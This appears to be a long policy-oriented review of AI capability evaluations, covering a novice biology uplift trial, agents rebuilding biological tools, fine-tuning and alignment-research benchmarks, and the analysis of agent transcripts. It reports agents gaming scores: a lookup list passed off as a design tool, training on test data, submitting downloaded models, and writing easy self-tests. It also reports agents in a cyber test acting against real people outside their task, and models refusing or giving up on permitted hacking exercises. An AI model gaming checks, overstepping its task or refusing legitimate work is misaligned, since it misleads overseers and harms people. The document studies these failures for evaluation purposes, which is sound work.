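In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of beginners in a real laboratory. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

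Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants knew the goal of each task but received no instructions for reaching it. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

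The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, but even that could be due to chance (P = 0.059). The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached each of them except one.

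After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have lowered the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The trial's designers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the central tasks. At the actual completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

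An uplift trial like this one also tests how well beginners can draw out a model's capabilities. These beginners had four hours of training in using AI, and the companies' safety filters were off. Even so, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the model to examine. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and heavier users were no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

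A virologist, or a well-designed automated tester, might have got much better results from the same models. The trial's score is still relevant to a rule about what ordinary members of the public can do with a chatbot. But an average over 77 volunteers is weak evidence of what the most capable and determined of them could do, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as the worst case.

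### What the transcripts revealed

Many readers took the result as evidence that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing and can't easily get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) challenges that reading. For the paper, SecureBio and the research organisation RAND used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find where people had gone wrong.

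They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with a step that needs no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set and a method for joining them. The original study recorded 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had also requested wrong pieces and then used those.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group who got that far |
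|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 56 people, 31 went wrong at a step that a computer could have done, and 17 went wrong in the laboratory. Of the 29 who began with a workable plan, 12 (41%) succeeded. Those 12 were 21% of the whole group. The 41% rate may overstate how well the whole group would have done with workable plans, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in the laboratory. It still weakens the case that manual skill was the main barrier.

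The models often gave wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the mid-2025 models were much worse than the newer ones at handling badly written prompts. An expert who writes good prompts by habit would probably have missed that weakness and overestimated how much the models would help a beginner. If newer models answer a clumsy question nearly as well as a careful one, prompting skill should matter less, and so should the choice between expert and automated testers, at least for questions of this kind.

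The trial's results were soon out of date. OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, so participants did not use the same models throughout. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after the last session, and the reanalysis followed almost nine months later. A regulator who cited the trial today as evidence that chatbots don't help beginners would be relying on results from models more than a year old.

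Saved transcripts make part of a trial reusable. A tester can put the participants' questions to a new model within hours and ask a biologist to mark the answers. This works best for the first question in each conversation, since a better answer would have changed what the participant asked next. The method also can't show whether participants would have followed the new model's advice correctly.

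### Rebuilding biological tools

AISI and SecureBio published an automated test called ReproBAIT in October 2026. It measures whether an AI agent can rebuild a biological AI tool, such as a program that designs proteins, from a published description. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers withhold details of their tools partly to prevent misuse. That precaution is much less effective if an agent can work out the missing details.

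*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which each agent received training data and either the abstract or the full text of the paper about the tool it had to rebuild. The agent then had 12 hours on one graphics processor, without internet access. A separate computer scored the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the original's. The table shows averages over three attempts with the full paper.

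| Tool | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| A private tool that designs molecules | 100.7% | 99.5% |
| ProteinMPNN, which finds a protein sequence to fit a given shape | 109.5% | 90.5% |
| RFdiffusion3, which designs new protein structures | 22.8% | 99.6% |

The 99.6% is false because GPT-5.6 Sol supplied a list of known structures to look up instead of building a tool that designs them. Claude Opus 5's best attempt on the same tool scored 60.0%, but almost all its structures lacked a feature common in natural proteins, which may have made the test easier to pass. Muthupandiyan and colleagues found these problems by examining the structures themselves. An automated tester that reported only the scores would have greatly overstated what GPT-5.6 Sol had done, so experts are useful for checking successes as well as producing them.

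Repeated attempts also mattered, because Claude Opus 5's three scores on RFdiffusion3 were 7.4%, 60.0% and 1.1%. A tester who ran it once would probably have found little capability. Muthupandiyan and colleagues emphasise the best attempt because someone who wanted the tool would keep the best version. They also warn that the agents may have remembered the two public tools from training, and found moderate evidence of this.

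The average attempt cost between $12.73 and $31.24, depending on the tool. At those averages, the 72 attempts in the main experiment (four models, three tools, two levels of information and three tries) cost about $1,500. The participants in Active Site's trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At an assumed $20 an hour, their time would cost about $450,000, not counting equipment or staff.

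ReproBAIT was also easy to reuse. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on the day AISI published ReproBAIT, and had results for the new model within three weeks. The version of the model without safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks.

### Simulating the laboratory

Newer automated tests try to cover some laboratory work as well as protein design on a computer. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which an agent interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that earlier tests often used images chosen for scientific papers, which are clearer than what scientists usually see. Using raw data should make the test more relevant to beginners, who have to work out why an experiment failed from whatever data they have.

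*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests how well agents decide what to do next, which is a different task from interpreting a result. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave agents the evidence available at the time, and asked for the next step. The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The criteria depend on what the laboratory decided, so an agent could lose marks for proposing a different but equally good experiment.

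The agents often had the knowledge they needed, because a one-sentence hint could bring it out, as hints did for GPT-5 on the university network. An expert who knows which evidence matters could get more from these models than an automated tester that only repeats the question. But here too, the hint may supply the hardest part of the answer.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes a more ambitious simulation. Turner (2026) quotes the description in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and to design a way to check the results, which would have taken several weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to operate instruments, handle samples and recover from its own mistakes, and nobody guided it after the run began.

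A simulation can compress those weeks and is easy to repeat with the next model. But it contains only the failures its designers thought to include, and real cells die for other reasons too. The simulated laboratory was also well equipped, so the test is more relevant to a state or a company than to an amateur. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying, which makes the test hard to use in a rule.

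Developers' safety documents also include simpler tests. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight in biology and chemistry, ranging from questions about laboratory protocols to predictions of how proteins function. The GPT-6.2 card adds one called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The correct answers come from 21 unpublished results that OpenAI collected from seven academics, so the model can't have read them in the literature. The set is small, but experts have to run new experiments to add to it.

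### Experts who question the model

OpenAI also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to question a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards turned off about existing and new biological threats. According to the passage Turner quotes, the experts used short, open-ended prompts to imitate a non-specialist looking for dangerous ideas. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" in creative or new ways.

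The experts used their full knowledge to judge the answers but deliberately held back when asking the questions, so their finding is about what a beginner might get from the model. It doesn't show what two pandemic scientists could get by trying as hard as they can, which is what an inspectorate would want to know about a government laboratory. OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details secret, because publishing them could point people towards harmful ideas, but outsiders have only the overall conclusion.

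SecureBio's assessment of the same model combined automated tests with virologists' questioning of the model. A blind contest like the one proposed earlier would measure the gap between the two methods, and beginners could form a third group. If the groups submitted only written answers, the contest would take days instead of months because nobody would have to carry out the experiments. However, it would miss faults that appear only in the laboratory.

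Some evidence suggests that expert testers would do best on tasks that need creativity. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares AI agents with PhD biologists who had at least two years of coding experience. The best models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures, but results were mixed on tasks that needed creativity. The comparison covers skill at biology rather than skill at testing a model, but an automated tester that is weak at creative biology will probably be weak at prompting another model to do it and at recognising when that model has succeeded.

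### The case for trials with people

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that uplift should be a central measure of AI safety. They point out that a red team usually stops when a model produces something harmful, and rarely checks whether anyone could use it or could have found it with a search engine. They define the uplift ratio as

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

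They also recommend testing the AI alone, to see whether people add anything to its answers or merely pass them on. Active Site's trial had no AI-only group. A chatbot can't handle test tubes, but it could have chosen the DNA by itself, and testing that step during the trial would have exposed the bad advice more than a year before the reanalysis did.

The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But in a trial with 20 people in each group, where everyone has a 5% chance of success with or without AI, the ratio would be infinite about 23% of the time. A regulator should look at the number of successes before reacting.

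Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give a fivefold increase as an example. Active Site's trial meets that standard, because it would almost certainly have detected the effect if AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 33%. The result is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, though it leaves smaller effects uncertain.

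Earlier trials were mostly smaller or less well documented. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine, with ratios between 0.94 and 2.5 where one was published. Most of the nine tested written plans or answers rather than laboratory work. Two of Anthropic's studies on planning how to acquire a biological weapon found ratios of 2.1 and 1.5 for the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and only the 2.1 was statistically significant. Because trials of one model can vary this much, a single small trial is a poor basis for saying that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

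The usual objection to trials is that they cost too much and finish too late, and Vaccaro and colleagues accept that repeating one for every new model would be unworkable. They propose predicting uplift from automated scores instead. Researchers would use past trials to fit an equation of the form

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ,

where each B is a model's score on an automated test and each β is the weight given to that test. New models would need only the automated tests, and people would take part in occasional spot checks or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit.

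This is a sensible way to divide the work, but there are hardly any data for it. Nine trials with different tasks and participants, several without a published ratio, are too few to estimate more than one or two weights. The relationship between automated scores and uplift could also change. In mid-2025, models could beat experts on question sets and still give beginners little help. If 2026 models respond better to clumsy questions, the same automated score may now correspond to more uplift, and an equation fitted to the old trials would underestimate the danger.

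Automated tests that imitate beginners might predict uplift better. The Active Site transcripts contain thousands of questions from people who didn't know the right terms or left out important information, and testers could put similar questions to each new model. An inspectorate could keep a laboratory, an approved trial design and a list of willing participants ready, so that it could start a trial within weeks if these scores rose suddenly. The participants would still need time to grow their cells.

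## AI research tasks given to agents and to human researchers

An agreement might limit models' ability to do AI research, because a model with that ability could help its owner build a stronger successor. An automated tester also needs this ability, since building scaffolds, fine-tuning models and working out why they fail are all AI research. METR (2026) lists elicitation among the kinds of frontier AI research where progress should require few resources to verify.

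If an agreement caps how good models may be at AI research, the best automated tester may be a model that the agreement forbids. The inspectorate would then need an exemption or have to use a weaker agent and allow for a larger error. It is also hard to decide where to set the cap. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of AI research speeding up substantially before AI fully automates it.

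### Short and long budgets

On the AI research tasks in METR's RE-Bench (2024), agents did better than human experts at low budgets and worse at high ones. PaperBench, a 2025 test of replicating published AI papers, showed the same pattern. Those agents are long out of date, but in July 2026 METR still considered the pattern a good description of agents.

METR explains the difference between agents and human researchers with a model of apple-picking. In this model, an agent can reach only certain kinds of improvement, which it finds quickly and cheaply. After that, more spending yields little further improvement, and a second copy of the agent mostly finds the same improvements as the first. People are slower but can reach improvements that the agent can't.

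METR proposed the expenditure horizon to measure where people overtake agents. It is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. This is the same idea as the point where G(e) = 0, except that effort is measured in dollars and the work is a research task instead of testing a target model.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that a further 1% improvement would take about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model. It then gave agents five days and up to $10,000 each to improve a record from March 2026.

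| Model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | If it costs $2,500 | If it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The horizon depends heavily on the assumed cost of human work, which METR thinks it probably underestimated. The agents' own scores were also unreliable. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR measured their final programs again.

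The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the ideas from the two better models, but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants, largely by changing a few settings. An automated tester that worked this way would quickly run out of standard prompts and settings to try, and a bigger budget would not make up for the ideas it missed.

An inspectorate can also use METR's curves to help decide when to bring in experts. If experts improve a result by 1% for every $2,500, they improve it by 0.4% for every $1,000. Once another $1,000 spent on the agent would improve the result by less than that, the money is better spent on experts. This point comes before the agent's expenditure horizon, because the horizon also counts the agent's cheap early gains. The rule assumes that the agent hasn't already used up the experts' best ideas, and it doesn't account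 for experts and agents possibly doing better together.

### Agents that fine-tune other models

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the fine-tuning part of elicitation. Each agent was given a small model that had not yet been trained to be a useful assistant, and had ten hours on one graphics processor to raise the model's score on a particular test. The agent could search the web and choose its own data and methods, but could not train on the test questions or submit a different model. The experiment covered four models and seven tests, ranging from mathematics to health advice.

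| Version of the small models | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained, plain question | 7.5% |
| Untrained, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Fine-tuned by the best agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| Official versions from the models' developers | 51.1% |

A later version of *PostTrainBench* put the best agent at 27.9%. The 18.1% score from adding a few examples to the prompt is more useful for testers. Adding them takes minutes, yet it achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that the best agent got from ten hours of training, and only five of the 22 agent set-ups scored higher. A tester who went straight to fine-tuning could easily report a lower score than one who wrote a better prompt.

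The official versions are a poor stand-in for a human competitor because their developers used thousands of hours of computing and wanted models that were good at many things, while each agent had ten hours to improve a model's score on one test. Agents sometimes beat the official versions on narrow targets. One got a Gemma model to 89% on calling software tools correctly, compared with 67% for Google's own version. This is encouraging because capability tests usually have narrow targets too, but the untrained models scored under 2% on that test, probably because they didn't produce the required format, and teaching a format is easier than drawing out a difficult skill.

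The agents' scores depended heavily on their scaffolds. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max averaged 19.7% in OpenAI's scaffold and 7.7% in a general-purpose one, where the models it trained barely improved. An automated tester therefore has its own elicitation gap, and if its developers set it up badly, it will underestimate every model it tests.

Some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model and submitting it as their own work. Rank and colleagues used a language model to catch this and gave those runs the untrained model's score. In a test for a dangerous capability, undetected cheating like this would raise a false alarm.

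### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the study mentioned earlier, compared agents with 28 experienced researchers on fixing bad behaviour in small models. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks, and sycophancy, which here means abandoning the truth to agree with a user. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of published methods, proposed one of its own, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It then shared the result with the other four and tried again.

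Three to five public tests measured each failure. On each test, the score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that the training had closed:

(score after training − score before)/(1 − score before).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which penalizes uneven results. A method that closed 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three tests would score 43%, while one that closed 90%, 90% and 0% would score zero. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. A separate program checked each method's code for use of test data or answers copied from a stronger model.

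The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (on sycophancy) to 96% (on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how it is graded). On all ten failures, the leading method also improved behaviour on a test the agents had never seen.

The human researchers had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven after an average of 6.4 hours, though the agents and the researchers worked under very different conditions.

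| | Agents | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 48 hours for each of five agents | Up to 8 hours each |
| Attempts | About 150 scored methods for each failure | 30 ideas in total |
| Feedback | A score after every attempt | None before submission |
| Cost per hour | About $4, not counting graphics processors | $150 |

Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not revise their ideas. They also note that taking the best of about 150 noisy scores exaggerates the agents' result. A clear score favours agents because they can keep trying things until it improves, so 150 quick attempts can make up for many bad ideas. A researcher who never sees the score can't use it to correct a bad idea.

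On deception, the best human idea did far better than the typical one. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six researchers' methods averaged 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, so that proposal would have closed roughly 60–70% of the gap. One researcher came fairly close to the agents in a single attempt without feedback. An inspectorate that can hire only a few experts should choose them carefully, because an average expert may add little.

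Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960 in model use, less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours. At that price, an inspectorate could run the agents on every model it tests, even if it thinks the contest made them look better than they are.

### Whether human ideas helped the agents

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, which suggests that agents don't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to begin on this kind of problem.

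Both groups began with the same survey of published research, so this result doesn't show that human ideas are useless. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey from one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though with only one run the drop could be chance. Agents also relied heavily on published techniques, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same one. They may therefore do worse at elicitation when the best technique for a new model is unpublished.

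Agents could sometimes be pushed away from the obvious methods. In two further runs, a language model rejected any proposal that wasn't novel enough, and the agents matched or beat the ordinary runs on the scored tests. An inspectorate could use a similar filter on some of its automated testers so that they don't all try the same methods.

The study also had a weaker agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work for about 60 hours on training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. An inspectorate testing the world's most capable model would also have to use a weaker agent to train it. The resulting model scored 65% on a combined measure of behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model. But judging whether a stronger model behaves well may be much easier than judging its best scientific work.

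### A stronger model with a weak teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that is closer to capability elicitation. The goal was to draw out a strong model's ability using only training examples from a weaker one. Testers of the most advanced models face the same problem when nobody can write correct examples.

As with locked models, the score was the share of a performance gap that the method recovered. Here the gap was between the weak teacher's score and the strong model's score when trained on correct answers.

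Two researchers spent seven days improving four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, for about $18,000. They used 800 agent-hours, many times what two people would normally work in a week. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they settled on similar ideas and recovered much less, though still almost three times as much as the researchers. Giving the agents different, vague starting points fixed this, but prescribing a sequence of steps made them perform worse.

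The agents' best method also worked on mathematics, where it recovered 94%, and on coding, where it recovered 47%. The method made no statistically significant difference when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea at that scale and scored it in a simple way, so the failure may be weak evidence about agents in general. It is still a reason to be cautious about results from very small models.

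A more serious problem for testers is that the agents could submit each idea to a server that scored it against the correct answers. An inspectorate testing an ability that no person or other model has would not have those answers, so its automated tester could not improve its methods in the same way. The inspectorate could have it practise on easier tasks with known answers, but would then have to assume that the same methods work on the harder ones.

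Some agents also bypassed the teacher. In a task that required judging whether code was correct, one agent ran the code to get the answer. Anthropic disqualified such entries. If they counted in a capability test, the target model would get credit for the tester's work, as it did when some of Qian and colleagues' scaffolds used fixed rules.

### Building an agent without a ready-made score

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested models on building agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices against contracts or rebooking airline passengers. Unlike in the studies above, the models had to work out part of the measure of success themselves. Each model building an agent could question a simulated client, played by a language model that gave details only when asked. The builder then wrote the agent and could make its own test to improve it. A hidden test determined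 the final score.

Srivastava and colleagues use "elicitation" to mean getting requirements out of the client, which is different from capability elicitation. People drew out 83% of the requirements, while Claude Opus 5, the best model, drew out 65%. This shows that people asked the client better questions, but it doesn't measure who could get more out of a target model. The skill would still be useful to an automated tester that had to ask a virologist what counts as a good answer before testing for one.

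Only two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Opus 4.8 as a coding assistant, so the study compared people with AI to AI alone. Srivastava and colleagues compared the agents these people built with three that Claude Opus 4.8 built alone. The human average was higher on four tasks and the model's on three. The better of the two people beat the model's average on six of the seven, though picking the better of two attempts favours the humans. On average, people's better questioning therefore gave their finished agents only a modest advantage.

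The models were much worse at judging their own work. In 65% of the builds that used a self-made test, the agent scored nearly perfectly on it, usually within two or three rounds. Half of these tests had fewer than eight examples. Claude Opus 4.8's self-graded scores rose by an average of 16.9 points during a build, while its scores on the hidden test rose by only 3.2.

An automated tester with this weakness could write an easy test and stop once the target model did well on it, even though better elicitation would have raised the model's score on harder tasks. It could also report large gains that don't exist. The builders in Qian and colleagues' puzzle experiment had a much better guide, because they were given 195 sample questions with answers. An inspectorate should probably have experts write the practice questions, even if it leaves the rest of the work to software.

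### From research tasks to drawing out a capability

These results suggest that agents with a reliable automatic score can already do a few days of elicitation as well as many researchers. Similarly, METR's June 2026 progress report found that agents at AI companies complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress is easy to verify.

The human participants in these comparisons may also be weaker than a good expert red team. They had four hours, eight hours or a week, and Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop strong ideas than their 28 participants did. Similarly, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says its time horizons are closer to what a new hire can do than to what a professional who knows the job well can do. A red team that has tested one company's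 models for a year knows how they tend to fail and which tricks worked last time, and none of these studies measured how much that knowledge helps.

It also appears that no published study has run the direct contest proposed earlier, in which an automated agent and an expert red team work on the same model with its safeguards off. Organisers could run it twice, once with a score after every attempt and once with a score only at the end. If the agent won only when it was scored after every attempt, an inspectorate would know to use agents where it has a good automatic check and to save its experts for other tasks.

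## Why the gap differs between cyber, biology and AI research

Agents do best at drawing out ability when software can score every attempt. Hacking tests nearly always allow this, biology tests often don't, and AI research includes both automatically scored tasks and open-ended projects. The fields also differ in how long an attempt takes, how much practical skill the work needs, and how dangerous a realistic test would be.

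| | Cyber | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can software confirm success? | Usually, and at once | For questions and computer models, but not for laboratory work | Only when the task has a score |
| Time for one attempt | Minutes to about two days | Minutes to hours on a computer, weeks in a laboratory | Half an hour to several days |
| Practical skill outside text | Little | Substantial, though bad planning stopped more beginners in the DNA task | Little manual skill, but a lot of judgement about which ideas to pursue |
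| Danger of a realistic test | Moderate, because agents can reach real systems | High, so testers use harmless substitutes | Low with small models |

Testers improve by seeing what failed and trying again, so their progress depends on how quickly they can check each attempt. In the eight weeks that Active Site's laboratory trial lasted, one agent could do about 2,700 of the half-hour training runs in Chen and colleagues' alignment study, or make 87 attempts at Zero Energy at GPT-6.2 Astra's median time. Participants in the laboratory trial had to wait for cells to grow before they knew whether they had made a mistake. Running more copies of an agent would allow more attempts, but each copy would still have to wait for results before it could learn from them.

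Danger limits how realistic a test can be. A simulated company network is fairly close to a real one, closer than a harmless virus is to a deadly one. Cyber tests carry risks too. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and had resumed most testing by October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access. The agents had internet access because real attackers have it, so the new controls may also lower their scores.

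### Refusals, faults and agents that give up

Software can confirm that an attack succeeded, but to find out why one failed, testers read transcripts, the full records of what an agent wrote, which tools it used and what the tools returned. AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises. Staff read a sample of the failures, then used message counts, keyword searches and another language model to look for patterns.

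One model refused in at least 30% of its attempts. Staff noticed because these transcripts were unusually long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of the same apology. It usually submitted the apology as an answer, using the submission tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. For another model, 31% of transcripts contained a warning about the developer's usage policy.

On ten exercises that no model solved, three of the older models spent 20–60% of their messages declaring the task impossible, asking for more information or telling the user what to do. Two models barely used their reasoning mode even though staff had set it to "high", which looks more like a fault in the set-up than a lack of ability. AISI didn't fix these problems and rerun the exercises, so nobody knows how many more the models would have solved.

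The newest models in that study, from 2025, rarely gave up in this way, but the problem remains. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, gave two recent models a long budget for exploiting known software flaws. More than 90% of ordinary runs ended because the agent stopped with budget left. When the researchers kept one model going and improved how it summarised its earlier work, its score on 21 of the tasks rose from 32.4% to 67.0%. In 11–14% of the cases compared, an agent also later achieved something it had recorded as impossible.

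A time limit can have a similar effect. In Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex scored 11.4 percentage points below its predecessor on a set of computer tasks. It ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older model, and the instructions didn't mention the limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer one led by 7 points. The original ranking was misleading, but the newer model isn't necessarily better overall, because these may have been the easier tasks.

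Faults in the tests themselves can distort scores. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from many testers. A scoring bug led one test to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%, and overly strict grading led another to underestimate Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. Other faults raise scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a scaffold that contained examples from the test it was used on. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) nevertheless concludes that most AI risk evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case.

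### How a misread failure lowers the score

Suppose a model can solve a share s of the tasks, but refusals or broken tools spoil a share v of its attempts. A tester who counts the spoiled attempts as failures will report

s(1 − v).

If s is 40% and v is 30%, the reported score is 28%. If the capability threshold is 35%, the tester would wrongly report that the model is below it. Repeating the test would only give a more precise measurement of the wrong figure.

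Dividing 28% by 0.7 gives the right answer only if the spoiled attempts were on tasks of average difficulty. That assumption is risky because refusals may well cluster on the most dangerous tasks. Without it, the true score could be anywhere from 28%, if every spoiled attempt would have failed, to 58%, if every one would have succeeded. The tester should report that range, or fix the fault and run the tasks again.

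Some tests already distinguish between causes of failure. The judge in *BixBench3* (2026), a test of computational biology, uses one label for agents that couldn't get their tools working and others for agents that misread the data or chose the wrong settings. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports a separate refusal rate for hacking exercises but counts refusals as failures in the main score.

The error can grow when an automated tester runs the whole process, because it uses each score to decide what to try next. If a missing program makes a good scaffold fail, the tester may abandon the scaffold and use the rest of its budget on worse ones. An engineer who read the transcript would see "command not found" and install the program.

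### Following a long run

Transcripts get harder to read as runs get longer. In October 2026, AISI and Meridian Labs, a software developer, released Transect, a free tool that helps with this by showing a run on a timeline (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026). Some layers of the timeline show recorded facts, such as how many tokens the agent used or when it started a sub-agent to do part of the work. In other layers, a language model labels what the agent was doing at each step, using categories the testers defined. Reviewers can click any label to see the passage behind it.

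Pilditch and colleagues analysed a run of almost 13 million tokens in which an agent tried to answer the research question of an unpublished AI paper. The agent spent much of the early part of the run sorting out permissions and tools, often with a person's help. Writing and reviewing the manuscript then took about three-quarters of the tokens. The judge labelled only two of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming hypotheses.

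The model may be bad at having ideas. It is also possible that the judge missed ideas that came up during other work, because it gave each output a single label, or that the early trouble with permissions left less room for research. Transect can't show which explanation is right, but it gives testers something specific to change, such as the permissions, before they rerun the test.

The judge labelled every output five times and gave the same research label each time for 82% of them. Pilditch and colleagues point out that consistent labels can still be wrong, and that only comparing them with human experts' labels would show how often. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.7. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* that AI judges sometimes favour their own outputs.

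### When AI judges err

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) measured how well two AI judges spot faults that invalidate a test result, using human verdicts as the standard.

| Fault | Share found by GPT-5.4 | Share found by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could guess the answer | 93% | 44% |
| The agent had access to the answer | 70% | 42% |
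| Unclear answer format | 25% | 45% |
| Broken tools | 74% | 17% |

Broken tools were the hardest to judge overall. GPT-5.4 found most of them, but only about one in six of its reports was right, by a rough calculation from the published figures. Commands often fail during normal work, so a judge has to know what the test's designers intended. In one test, for example, installing missing software was part of the exercise, but the judges reported the missing software as a fault.

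These figures are uncertain. There were few confirmed cases of broken tools, so GPT-5.4's true rate could be anywhere from 42% to 100%. The human reviewers had also seen the AI verdicts, which may have influenced their own. Mohl and colleagues used mid-range models and did little to tune them, so better judges are probably possible.

A keyword search isn't enough to detect refusals. When Dubois and colleagues searched transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they missed refusals that used different words. Language models can recognise these, but they sometimes start doing the task they are supposed to grade, or report things that aren't in the transcript.

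Testers also need to recheck a judge's accuracy for each new model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a judge's error rate can depend on the runs it reads, so a rate measured on one agent doesn't generally apply to another. An inspectorate would need people to check a random sample of transcripts from each new model. It could then correct the results using the judge's measured miss rate, as *Catching One in Five* (2026) recommends for commercial agents.

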